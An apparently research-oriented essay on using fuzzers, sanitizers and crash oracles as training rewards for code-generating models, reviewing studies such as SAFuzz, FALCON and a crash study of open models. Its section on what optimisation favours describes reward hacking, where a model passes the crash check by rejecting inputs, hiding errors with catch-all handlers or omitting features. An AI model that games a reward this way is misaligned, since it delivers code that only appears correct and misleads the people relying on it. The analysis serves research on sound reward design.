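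A low chance of detection does less harm in training than it does to an engineer who tests one program once. With a one-in-a-million fault, a rollout loses its reward about 6 percent of the time. If the model makes the same mistake in thousands of rollouts, the faulty version receives slightly less reward on average than the correct one, so the updates weakly discourage it. This works only if the fuzzer's random seed changes during training. Otherwise, if the fuzzer missed a fault once, it would miss it every time.

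### Why coverage guidance breaks the formula

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that each input is drawn independently of the others. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates both assumptions by design, because it builds later inputs from earlier ones.

In the toy program that crashes on "HI!", a blind guess has one chance in 16.8 million of triggering the crash. Once the corpus holds an input that begins with "HI", the fuzzer only has to change the third byte to "!", and the chance per run may be closer to one in a thousand. At that rate, the crash is more than ten thousand times as likely as before, even though the program hasn't changed.

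Coverage guidance makes the fuzzer much better at finding faults, but it makes the 3/n bound too low. Suppose a fuzzer runs 60,000 inputs and first reaches the branch that guards a fault at input 59,000. Only the last 1,000 inputs had a realistic chance of triggering the fault. They support a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.003, which is sixty times the bound the whole run appears to give.

A tester could restore the assumptions by freezing the corpus at the end of the run and generating a final batch of inputs from it, each with fresh random mutations. The 3/n bound would then be valid for that batch, but only for faults that mutating the frozen corpus can trigger. Lee and Böhme (2025) did something similar in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. For their experiments on independent inputs, they switched off coverage guidance in AFL++ and the stages that mutate inputs in a fixed order.

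### Estimating risk from rare paths

Böhme's alternative comes from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. Species seen only once are the most informative, because a sample with many of them is probably far from complete. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program.

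Let f₁ be the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, puts the probability that the next input takes a new path at

f₁ / n.

One way to see why is to pick any of the n inputs and suppose it had come last. It would have discovered a new path only if no other input took that path, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

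This estimate also gives an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals an error. Suppose two inputs belong to the same species only if they take the same path and either both trigger an error or neither does. If no error has occurred so far, every input that triggers one must belong to a species the fuzzer hasn't seen. The residual risk therefore can't exceed the chance that the next input reveals a new species. Böhme adds that the guarantee covers only errors that the sanitizer or other analysis can recognise.

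If 12 paths occurred exactly once in 60,000 inputs, the Good–Turing estimate is 0.0002. That is four times the 3/n bound, so the simpler rule gives a tighter result when inputs are independent. The advantage of Good–Turing is that its estimate rises when the fuzzer reaches a new part of the program and the number of paths seen once jumps, while 3/n keeps falling.

This happened abruptly in an experiment with AFL and the image library libjpeg-turbo. Böhme used a related formula to forecast statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the fuzzer had executed. Eight of 11 forecasts came within one percentage point. But after ten minutes, when coverage was 70.5 percent, the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7 percent, and coverage actually reached 83.3 percent. The fuzzer had found inputs that gave it access to new code, and nothing in the earlier sample indicated that it would.

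Böhme nevertheless judged the estimators reasonably accurate after fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing, because the chance of finding a given error rises during the run. An engineer who relied on them might have to continue fuzzing for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes two new classes of estimators to correct for this.

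Lee and Böhme identify a second problem, which arises when species are small pieces of code, such as basic blocks, because one input can discover many at once. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used section of a program. The number of blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Their own estimator instead uses the number of inputs that reach at least one such block, and it rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

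On eight real programs fuzzed without coverage guidance for 24 hours, the new estimator's median error in predicting new coverage was a fifth of Good–Turing's. But on four programs with known bugs, it overestimated the risk of bugs by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most newly covered code contains no bug.

The results were worse for coverage-guided fuzzing. One existing estimator underestimated the chance of new coverage by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, which would give a tester false confidence. Two others, including an adapted version of the new method, overestimated it by a factor of between 10 and 100 on average.

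A function from a short training task, such as `largest`, has few distinct paths, and after a few thousand inputs each path has probably occurred many times. The estimate is then f₁/n = 0, even if the function contains a division that fails for one value in four billion. Lee and Böhme avoid zero estimates by replacing a count of zero with one, but the resulting estimate, 1/n, depends only on the length of the run.

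So none of these methods can give a trustworthy probability for a clean run that lasts a few seconds. A simpler way to use coverage is to decide when to stop. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of ending a campaign when it finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. A reward that used a rule like this would test programs with the fewest branches the least, including those that do almost nothing.

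### Errors that sanitizers miss

Even if the fuzzer reaches the fault, the sanitizer may not report it. The abstract of the talk *Sanitizers' Blind Spots* attributes such misses to design limits, compiler optimisation and bugs in the sanitizers. All three reduce c in the Bayes calculation, because a program whose only error goes unreported counts as one that can't crash.

The clearest design limit concerns overflows within a single object. Take this record:

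```c
struct account { char name[8]; int is_admin; };
```

If a program copies 12 bytes into the eight-byte array `name`, the last four overwrite `is_admin`, the next field in the record. AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around the record but not between its fields, so every byte of the copy lands in permitted memory. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, describes this as a general weakness of tools that use such zones. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can help when the code indexes `name` directly, because the compiler knows the array's length, but it won't catch the same overflow through an ordinary pointer.

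Accesses that jump over a forbidden zone should matter less in fuzzing than in ordinary testing, because if the input controls the index, the fuzzer will probably also try values that land in one. Trying more inputs doesn't help if the fault always overshoots by the same large distance.

AddressSanitizer's quarantine for freed blocks has a limited size, and *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) notes that errors involving freed memory may also go undetected once the quarantine is full. The program can then reuse a freed block for new data, and an access through the old pointer looks valid.

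Optimisation can remove an error before the sanitizer adds its checks. Since the compiler may do anything with undefined behaviour, it can replace a faulty operation with harmless code, or delete it if nothing uses the result. In *Don't Look UB*, Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023) searched systematically and found 17 Clang optimisations that suppress sanitizer reports. They then used static analysis and fuzzing to find 19 bugs that these optimisations had hidden in open-source projects, including WINE and NTFS-3G. Their customised optimiser avoids the problem with 4 percent more overhead.

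AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer are the most exposed to this problem because they insert their checks late in optimisation. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer is fairly resistant because Clang adds its checks earlier, according to *[RFC] Safe Optimizations for Sanitizers*, a proposal on LLVM's discussion forum. A training system can reduce the problem by compiling with little optimisation, but each run will then take longer. More generally, a program can behave differently in an instrumented build than in an ordinary one.

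Some misses are bugs in the tools. *Tech-ASan* (2025) tested several sanitizers on the Juliet suite, a large collection of small programs with deliberate faults. AddressSanitizer missed 56 memory errors in calls to `wcscpy`, a function that copies wide-character strings, and its latest version at the time still had the problem. Two alternative sanitizers did worse. GiantSan missed a further 913 faulty programs, while FloatZone missed 283 and raised 120 false alarms. Anyone who switches a training system to another sanitizer to save time should therefore check how much accuracy it loses.

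Sanitizer bugs that cause missed errors can persist because users don't notice when a report is missing. *UBfuzz* (2024) found that 66 percent of the sanitizer bug reports it examined concerned false alarms, which are easier to notice. To find misses, it generates programs that contain undefined behaviour and checks whether the sanitizer reports it. Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2025) also tested sanitizers and found that several fell short of what their designs should achieve because their implementations were incomplete or faulty.

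Finally, because MemorySanitizer can't share a build with AddressSanitizer, the usual fuzzing build doesn't detect uninitialised memory. It would pass this version of `largest`:

```c
int largest(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int best;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best;
}
```

The variable `best` starts with whatever value is already in its memory. If that value is zero, the function works for every list that contains a positive number. Detecting the error requires a second build with MemorySanitizer. To save time, the system can fuzz only the first build and then run the saved inputs on the second.

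### What optimisation favours

So far, q, c and d have described a fixed set of programs, but training changes that set. In the first example, 700 of the 1,000 programs were correct and 60 could crash. Suppose the model learns to replace those 60 with programs that never crash. The number of correct programs rises to 760 if the replacements are all correct, but stays at 700 if they are all wrong. Either way, every run is clean and the crash term reaches its maximum.

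In the second case, c has fallen to zero. A clean run used to raise the probability of correctness from 70 to 74 percent, but now leaves it at 70. The check has become uninformative because the model learned to pass it, so its usefulness at the start of training is a poor guide to its usefulness later.

A model can write code that avoids crashes without solving the task. The code can reject inputs, for example by returning an error for any list longer than 1,000 numbers. It can hide errors with a catch-all exception handler, or by replacing an index past the end of an array with the last valid one. It can also leave out a feature that would need complicated code, since a shorter program has fewer places to fail.

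The crash oracle gives a program that rejects a difficult input the same reward as one that handles it correctly, so the outcome depends partly on how often the model writes each kind of program. Suppose a rollout earns 1 if it doesn't crash and 0 if it does, and in a group of eight, four crash, three reject the input and one handles it correctly. The mean reward is 0.5, so each of the four clean rollouts gets an advantage of +0.5, and rejection gets three times as much total reinforcement as correct handling. Rejecting an input usually takes one line, while handling it may take twenty, so a model could easily start out preferring rejection.

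The reward also includes functional tests, which penalise this behaviour on the inputs they cover. For example, a program that returns 0 after an error gives the wrong answer on any test where the error occurs. The tests rule out the crudest ways of avoiding crashes.

It is weaker for all the other inputs, which are the reason for adding a fuzzer. For those inputs, the combined reward requires only that the program doesn't crash. In the message task, a program that rejects every field longer than 40 bytes would pass all five tests and any amount of fuzzing, although the task allows fields of up to 64 bytes.

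Tests are more likely to catch such a shortcut when it affects a larger share of valid inputs. Suppose a program wrongly rejects one valid input in 20, and the suite has ten tests drawn at random from the valid inputs. The probability that all ten miss the fault is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A fuzzer that runs 60,000 inputs will very probably try some of the valid inputs that the program rejects, but the program returns an error code each time instead of crashing, so the crash oracle records no failure.

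## Tests on programs with known faults

The value of a clean run depends on c, the share of wrong programs that can crash. No formula gives c, but researchers can estimate it by running a check on programs they already know to be right or wrong. They count the wrong programs it catches and the correct ones it fails. Both counts depend heavily on where the programs came from.

### Java programs with invited faults

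*SAFuzz*, whose harness generator came up earlier, includes a test of this kind. It uses 96 problems from CSES, an online collection of algorithm exercises with official tests. A language model wrote a Java solution to each problem for each of 12 prompts, giving 1,152 programs. One prompt used the original wording, and five kept the task but changed its presentation, for example by putting the constraints first. The other six encouraged a fault: a number type that is too small, a slow algorithm, very deep recursion, an off-by-one array index, a greedy strategy that doesn't suit the problem, or a subtle logical error. Programs that passed the official tests counted as clean, and the rest counted as buggy.

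The six ordinary prompts produced 171 buggy programs out of 576, or 30 percent. The six that asked for bugs produced 501, or 87 percent, which was three quarters of all the buggy programs. About half of all the buggy programs came from the four prompts about number types, slow algorithms, recursion and array indexes, which encourage the failures that the harness is designed to detect. The collection therefore probably makes fuzzing look better than it would on ordinary output.

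The harness runs on Jazzer and applies four oracles:

- The timeout oracle runs the solution in a separate thread and reports it if it takes too long.
- The crash oracle reports errors such as a null pointer or an array index out of range.
- The determinism oracle reports a program that gives different outputs for the same input.
- The overflow oracle looks for signs that a number outgrew its type, such as a negative result from large positive numbers.

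The determinism and overflow oracles check for more than crashes. Java wraps overflowing integers silently, so most overflows would go undetected without the overflow oracle. *SAFuzz* doesn't report detections by oracle, so its detection rate is an upper limit on the rate from checking only for crashes and hangs.

Half of the programs were used to train a component that predicts which programs are buggy. The other half, 336 buggy and 240 clean programs, formed the test set. The last column below doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its accuracy figures.

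| Method | Buggy programs caught (of 336) | Clean programs failed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, equal time for every program | 245 (73%) | about 43 |
| *SAFuzz* | 226 (67%) | about 11 |
| Generated unit tests | 163 (49%) | about 40 |
| Unit tests, then *SAFuzz* | 267 (79%) | at least 40 |

The *SAFuzz* paper's text gives 81.9 percent for equal-time fuzzing, but its results table gives 72.9 percent, which matches 245 out of 336. The full *SAFuzz* system skips programs that its predictor classifies as safe, which makes the fuzzing campaign much shorter but means it catches slightly fewer bugs.

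Fuzzing and unit tests caught partly different bugs. Unit tests written by a language model caught 163, and fuzzing the remaining programs caught 104 more. Neither method caught another 69. More fuzzing time would probably not have caught many of these, because the number of bugs caught rose quickly and then levelled off when the researchers varied the budget from 2 to 90 seconds per problem. They suggest that fuzzing mostly exposes runtime failures and does little to check whether the output is right.

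In this experiment, "buggy" means that a program failed the official tests, so the results measure how well fuzzing replaces a good test suite, not what it adds to one. A training system that had the official tests would already withhold the reward from all 336 buggy programs.

### False alarms and the reward

Equal-time fuzzing correctly classified 442 of the 576 test programs, or 76.7 percent. It caught 245 buggy programs and passed 197 clean ones, but it wrongly failed 43 others, or 18 percent of the clean programs.

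The same calculation gives only 11 false alarms for the combined method, which can't be right. The combined method rejects every program that the unit tests reject, so it must have at least their 40 false alarms. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 81 percent, but the paper reports 86.1 percent.

The low count for *SAFuzz* alone comes from testing fewer clean programs. Its predictor set aside 198 of the 240, leaving 42 for the fuzzer. About 11 of those, roughly a quarter, failed, so the check was no more reliable than in equal-time fuzzing.

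False alarms may come from faulty harnesses, timeouts on busy machines, or an overflow oracle that flags a correct negative answer as an overflow. Some alarms counted as false may point to real faults, because a program whose fault the official tests miss would count as clean.

An 18 percent false-alarm rate would do considerable damage in a reward. When all eight rollouts in a group are correct, an accurate check produces no update. If the check wrongly fails one, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.875 and the others get +0.125, and the model learns to avoid whatever set the failed program apart. If false alarms were independent, 79 percent of all-correct groups would contain at least one. In practice they would cluster on tasks with bad harnesses, so they would affect fewer groups but distort each one more.

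False alarms also do more damage as the model improves, because clean programs make up a larger share of those that fail. In the test set, where more than half of the programs were buggy, 15 percent of the programs that failed equal-time fuzzing were clean. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, that share would be 36 percent for ordinary prompts, where 30 percent of programs are buggy.

Sanitizers can produce far fewer false alarms than this. One experimenter fuzzed lean-zip, a compression program written in the proof language Lean, after removing the proofs and documentation to hide the verification from the AI agent doing the work. The agent, Anthropic's Claude, ran 16 fuzzers in parallel overnight, according to the blog kirancodes.me. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) on jmason.ie quotes a result of 105 million executions with no memory errors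 or undefined behaviour in the application code. The experiment did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. This is only one program, but it suggests that false alarms are more likely to come from the harness and the extra oracles than from the sanitizers.

### Judging a program by reading it

The predictor in *SAFuzz* works surprisingly well as a check on its own, even though it never runs the program. A language model reads the task and the code and gives a score from 0 to 10 for each of eight risks, including overflow, slow algorithms and faulty logic. A conventional classifier then combines these scores with six measures of the code's size and complexity.

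At the chosen threshold, the predictor sets aside 198 clean and 33 buggy programs. If every other program counted as faulty, the predictor would catch 303 of the 336 buggy programs and wrongly fail 42 of the 240 clean ones. It would then be correct on 87 percent of programs, compared with 77 percent for equal-time fuzzing.

Part of this success may come from training on the other half of the same collection, whose faults came from the same 12 prompts. But the predictor also did fairly well on a sample of problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. There it ranked a buggy program as riskier than a clean one 90 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

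Unlike a fuzzer, such a predictor produces no crashing input to back up its score. A model trained with that score as its reward could therefore learn to write code that only looks safe.

### Crashes in ordinary model output

*SAFuzz* doesn't report detection rates for its ordinary prompts separately. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on faults that the prompt didn't request in *The Illusion of Safety*. They gave 851 competitive-programming tasks to three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with a prompt that didn't mention security. They then compiled the C++ solutions with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and ran them on the tasks' public test inputs.

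Of the models' programs, 3,967 compiled and had at least one public test. They divide as follows:

| | Passed all tests | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report | 14 | 600 |
| No report | 750 | 2,603 |

About 19 percent of the programs that failed a test (600 of 3,203) also triggered a sanitizer report. This is close to the 20 percent assumed in the earlier worked example, and the consequences are similar. A report was strong evidence of a fault, since 98 percent of the programs with one also failed a test. Programs with a clean run passed every test only slightly more often than programs overall (22.4 versus 19.3 percent), so a clean run was weak evidence that a program was correct.

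These labels contain errors too. The study also ran human solutions that the original contests had accepted, and about a quarter of them failed at least one public test, possibly because some tasks allow several right answers or some programs ran out of time. If correct model programs failed as often, the estimate of c would rise only slightly, to about 20 percent.

The study used no fuzzer, so 19 percent is closer to a lower limit. A fuzzer would try inputs that the test authors didn't think of and make more of the wrong programs crash. It would also find faults in some of the 750 programs that showed no failure. The study can't show how many, and that number matters most for a reward that already includes tests. Running sanitizers on the existing test inputs would change the score of only 14 of the 764 programs that passed, or 1.8 percent.

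Mahmud and colleagues also tried to cover inputs beyond the tests with ESBMC, a bounded model checker. Such a tool searches for any input that causes an error, but follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, here ten. Among the models' programs that had run tests, ESBMC reported errors in 877, of which the sanitizers had flagged only 106. The difference can't be used to estimate what a fuzzer would add, because ESBMC allowed any input. In one program it flagged `n - 1` because n could be −2,147,483,648, the smallest value of its type, though the task excludes that value.

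An older study found a much higher share of crashes. In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) had GPT-4o solve 202 LeetCode problems in C and submitted the solutions to the site, which compiles them with AddressSanitizer. Twenty-five solutions failed. Four didn't compile, 12 stopped with a runtime error such as a buffer overflow or a signed integer overflow, two were too slow, and seven gave wrong answers. Of the 21 failed solutions that compiled, 57 percent crashed or triggered a report. Including the two that were too slow raises the share to 67 percent.

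With only 21 programs, the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 75 percent, which is still well above 19 percent. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. GPT-4o solved 88 percent of these problems, so its programs usually used a suitable algorithm and the remaining errors were often in the details. Only 19 percent of the three open models' programs passed all the tests, and a program based on the wrong algorithm can easily finish without a memory error. The language may also matter, because C programmers manage arrays by hand more often than C++ programmers do.

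Chong and colleagues also describe a wrong program that no crash oracle would catch. They asked GPT-4o to implement SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The program compiled and ran, but it gave the wrong fingerprint for every test input.

None of these models is recent, so the estimates may not apply to newer ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind could have a higher or lower c, depending on which kinds decline the most.

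### Comparing model code with human code

Chong and colleagues also used AFL to compare GPT-4o with human programmers. They took 15 data structures and algorithms from popular GitHub repositories, such as a linked list and a hash map, and had GPT-4o implement the same functions. AFL mutated files of instructions such as `insert 10` and recorded 451 distinct crashes in the model's code and 364 in the human code. The researchers concluded that the model's code crashes more.

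The counts don't support that conclusion. Three of the human programs, including the queue and the red-black tree, had a bug that prevented the researchers from fuzzing them. These programs add nothing to the human total, while the model's versions of them add 117 crashes to its total. Across the 12 programs with results on both sides, the model's programs had 334 crashes and the human programs had 364.

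Even this small advantage for the model may be noise. According to the paper, GPT-4o's AVL tree, a kind of search tree, was an exact copy of the human version, but AFL counted 58 crashes in one and 64 in the other. The relative difference between these counts is about as large as the one between the totals.

The harness discarded invalid instructions but passed on whatever numbers the fuzzer produced, so the programs had to handle invalid numbers themselves. The human-written graph program deliberately aborts if the number of nodes is negative, and AFL counts an abort as a crash. GPT-4o's version is almost the same but lacks this check, and it had 25 crashes against the human-written program's 40. The crash count may therefore have penalised the more careful program. All 15 of GPT-4o's programs had passed hand-written unit tests, but 12 of them crashed under AFL. A reward based on this harness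 would have failed most of them without showing whether they were wrong on any valid input.

The comparison by Mahmud and colleagues is more reliable because it uses test inputs that come with the task, which largely avoid this problem. They found sanitizer reports in 9.3 percent of the models' compiled programs and 2.6 percent of the human ones. Signed integer overflows were about eight times as frequent in the models' code, and heap buffer overflows about ten times as frequent. Some of the gap exists because the models' programs were wrong more often in general. After adjusting for the share of tests passed and for differences between tasks, the researchers estimate that the odds of a report are 2.15 times as high for model code (95 percent confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

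Among programs that passed every test, the order reverses, with the sanitizers flagging 3.6 percent of the human programs and 1.8 percent of the models'. The models passed all the tests far less often, so their successes may come mainly from easier tasks. Still, 27 human programs broke the rules of C++ even though a contest had accepted them and they passed the tests again. A reward that treats sanitizer reports as fatal would fail them, as it would fail the earlier `find` function.

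Larger comparisons often don't run the code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), for example, compares Python and Java programs using static analysis tools. The results of such tools can differ considerably from those of sanitizers. In the C++ study, one static analysis tool flagged between 33 and 46 percent of each model's programs and 45 percent of the human ones, so its results didn't show the gap that the sanitizers found.

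### Bugs that rarely crash

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested fuzzing on a collection at the other extreme from *SAFuzz*. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, for how the software should work. The program that drops the last byte of a 64-byte field has such a bug. Anthropic notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

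*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, an article on the news site Help Net Security, describes a benchmark of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each bug was fixed. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if at least one input produced a different output or return value in the fixed version than in the unfixed one.

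In the informed trials, the researchers told the model which rule was broken, but in the blind trials it had to work that out from the code.

| Method | Found blind (of 21) | Found when told the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review: the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs: the model argues that the code obeys its rules | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a solver searches for inputs that break a rule | 0 | 2 |
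| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

In the blind trials, a fuzzer might have run an input that triggers a bug with nothing to mark it as interesting. The informed result is harder to explain, because the model could have written the rule into the harness as a check. The model may have failed to express the rule in code, or mutation may not have reached a state that breaks the rule. The symbolic execution trials suggest a similar difficulty, since the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code but the engine confirmed only two.

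The model may have remembered some of the bugs from its training data. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. There were nine bugs that no tested model recalled. The newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs by blind code review, including five of those nine. Memory probably raised the code review scores, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 found nothing with a fuzzer.

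The benchmark also shows how incomplete a list of known faults can be. During the trials, the model reported 316 other distinct bugs in the same old versions, and another language model checked the reports. Anthropic said that maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them.

The fuzzing score doesn't estimate c for generated code. Anthropic chose the bugs because they were logic bugs, so a low score was likely. The code also comes from mature, widely used projects, where earlier testing has presumably removed many of the bugs that cause crashes. A model's first attempt at a C program hasn't been tested and should contain more of these bugs, at least until training against a crash oracle teaches the model to avoid them.

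## Training and repair experiments that use crashes as feedback

Tests on labelled programs don't show how feedback changes the code a model writes. In a repair loop, the model receives a report of the fault and rewrites the program, but its weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the report lowers the program's reward, and training updates the model's weights. In both cases, the model may remove the fault, or it may write code that is just as faulty but no longer triggers the report. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a held-out test that isn't used for feedback.

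Few training or repair experiments use crashes as feedback. Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no training run on C or C++ programs that based its reward on a coverage-guided fuzzer or AddressSanitizer. The closest is FALCON, whose attack scripts were discussed earlier. It uses a crash oracle along with several other checks, but no fuzzer.

### An early fuzz-and-repair loop

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) connects three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first writes a Python program, the second reviews it for vulnerabilities and can send it back up to four times, and the third fuzzes the result. The model proposes seed inputs, and the system mutates them according to their type for 150 iterations, for example by raising or lowering numbers and by shuffling, adding or removing characters in strings. If the program exits with an error, the coding agent gets the input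 and the error message, and the system reruns the revised program on the same inputs. The paper describes no coverage feedback, so the fuzzer cannot build on inputs that reached new code.

The fuzzing agent found crashes in only five of the 65 programs it processed, and the coding agent fixed all five. The programs were generated from SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks that invite known weaknesses. Incompatible dependencies and restricted permissions made the rest of the code hard to run.

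Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flagged 59 of the programs that GPT-4o wrote alone and 44 of those from the full system. The fuzzing agent can't have contributed much to this improvement, because it led to changes in only five programs and Bandit looks for risky patterns in the source code, which a crash fix may leave untouched. Most of the improvement probably came from the agent that reads the code.

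The paper's abstract claims "no compromise in functionality", but the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 90.85 to 87.80 percent. This three-point drop could be chance, or repeated requests for changes may sometimes break working code.

### How FALCON tests a program

Le and colleagues designed FALCON for security faults, many of which cause no crash. Suppose a function takes a file's name and should return that file from a folder of reports. The attacker, a language model, writes a script called a probe. The probe places a file containing a unique marker outside the folder, then calls the function with the name `../secret.txt`. If the function returns the marker, it has let the caller read a file outside the folder, a weakness known as path traversal.

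The probe records what happened without stating an expected output or giving a verdict, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the correct result, which language models often get wrong. The attacker sees the task description, the new code and one target function, and writes 5 to 10 probes for each target. It is not allowed to look at the benchmark's tests. Each probe runs as a separate process in a sandbox. It intercepts network calls and attempts to launch other programs, so an attempted attack is recorded but does not take effect.

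Twelve faithfulness rules then exclude misleading probes. Nine apply to the script before it runs. One of these rejects a script that prints a marker it produced itself, since the output would look like a leak even if the function were secure. The other three apply to the record of the run and check, for instance, that the target function was active when the suspicious event occurred. The rules excluded 11 percent of probes, most of which looked acceptable until they ran.

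The record, or trace, contains the input, the return value, any exceptions and side effects such as file access. A verifier examines it in up to three stages:

1. **Crash oracle.** The verifier reports a violation if the target ended abnormally because of a memory error or a sanitizer abort. An exception that the probe catches and records doesn't count at this stage.
2. **Weakness detectors.** Twenty-one fixed rules look for signs of a successful attack. Le and colleagues wrote each from an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The path traversal rule fires when the marker leaves its permitted folder. Another fires when the attacker's text appears inside a database query instead of in a separate parameter.
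3. **Model judge.** A language model reads the traces that remain undecided. It doesn't see the program's source code. A simple rule first clears traces with no recorded sign of trouble, which saves the cost of judging them.

The detectors also check for misbehaviour in programs that exit normally. A crash oracle would pass the function that returns the secret file, because reading a file and returning its contents is legitimate behaviour in any language. Returning this file is an error only because the caller isn't allowed to read it.

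### Accuracy on known inputs

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They ran programs written by three OpenAI models on the benchmark's own inputs and compared the verifier's verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests, which had already established whether the program behaved securely on each input.

| Check | Insecure cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
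|---|---|---|---|
| Crash stage only | 68.34% | 2.16% | 83.05% |
| Crash stage and detectors | 97.38% | 2.33% | 97.54% |
| All three stages, GPT-5-mini as judge | 99.83% | 2.73% | 98.68% |
| GPT-5.2 judging every trace | 99.82% | 23.92% | 87.99% |
| GPT-5.2 judging the source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 61.16% |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 33.58% | 17.95% | 56.68% |

The crash stage caught twice as many insecure cases as CodeQL, with about an eighth as many false alarms. The detectors found most of the insecure cases that the crash stage missed and added almost no false alarms. GPT-5.2 did much better when given a trace than when given source code, where it wrongly flagged half of the secure cases.

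The 68 percent isn't directly comparable to the 19 percent of wrong C++ programs that triggered sanitizer reports in the study by Mahmud and colleagues. CWEval's tasks target security weaknesses, and its labels don't count a program as insecure merely for giving a wrong answer. The per-language scores also imply that 52 of the 119 tasks are in C or C++, where many security weaknesses are memory errors. Le and colleagues don't break down the crash stage's result by language, and it could be much lower in Python.

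These figures also don't measure how well a system can find inputs that trigger faults, because the benchmark supplied the inputs. The verifier can detect a fault only if a probe triggers it. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 attacked programs that GPT-5.4 had written. The verifier flagged at least one probe in 20 percent of tasks with one probe per task, 36 percent with 5 to 10 probes, and 40 percent with 10 to 20. With a smaller attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, the rate levelled off at 17 percent. These rates don't measure the share of vulnerable programs that the attacker exposed, but they show that the result depends on the attacker's ability and probe budget.

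More probes also create more chances for a false alarm. The 2.33 percent rate in the table applies to a single input, so the rate per program could be higher. If false alarms were independent and just as common on generated probes, a secure program would fail at least one of five probes 11 percent of the time (1 − 0.9767⁵), and at least one of ten 21 percent of the time. False alarms probably cluster in certain programs, which would lower these percentages.

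### Five rounds of repair

In the repair experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each CWEval task and revised it over up to five rounds. Le and colleagues compared feedback from four sources: FALCON, CodeQL, a language model that judged the source code, and a version of the attacker that wrote complete security tests with expected outputs.

The held-out measure was Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks for which the model's single program passes all of the benchmark's functional and security tests. None of the four kinds of feedback used those tests. Each kind also produced its own score, the share of programs it rated secure.

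| Feedback | Change in its own score (points) | Change in held-out Func-Sec@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker's tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, Func-Sec@1 rose from 61.34 to 86.55 percent, or from 73 to 103 tasks, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The model judge's feedback scores were misleading. The judge rated many more programs secure after the revisions, but the programs did no better overall on the benchmark. These benchmark results differed widely by language, with Func-Sec@1 rising from 64 to 88 percent in Python and falling from 67 to 48 percent in C++. There were only 21 C++ tasks, so the drop amounts to four programs.

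The comparison with the attacker's own tests is the most useful one for choosing a test oracle. A language model proposed the attacks in both cases, but only the tests also required it to predict correct outputs. A wrong prediction makes a correct program fail the test, and the model then changes code it should have left alone. This probably explains why those tests produced no gain.

The crash stage can't account for most of FALCON's success. Func-Sec@1 rose by 26 points in C and 19 in C++, but also by 26 in Go, 26 in JavaScript and 28 in Python. Memory errors are rare in the last three languages, so the detectors and the model judge must have provided most of the useful feedback there. Crashes may have contributed much more in C and C++, but Le and colleagues didn't repeat the repair experiment without the crash stage.

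The gains were also much smaller on large projects. SusVibes is a benchmark of 186 tasks in existing Python repositories, with reference solutions that change 172 lines on average. Le and colleagues tested FALCON on it with three coding agents and four models. Averaged over the agents, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criteria rose by 3 to 5 points for each model. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 20.25 to 25.27 percent. The share that met the functional criteria rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points for each model.

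### Security rewards that don't run the code

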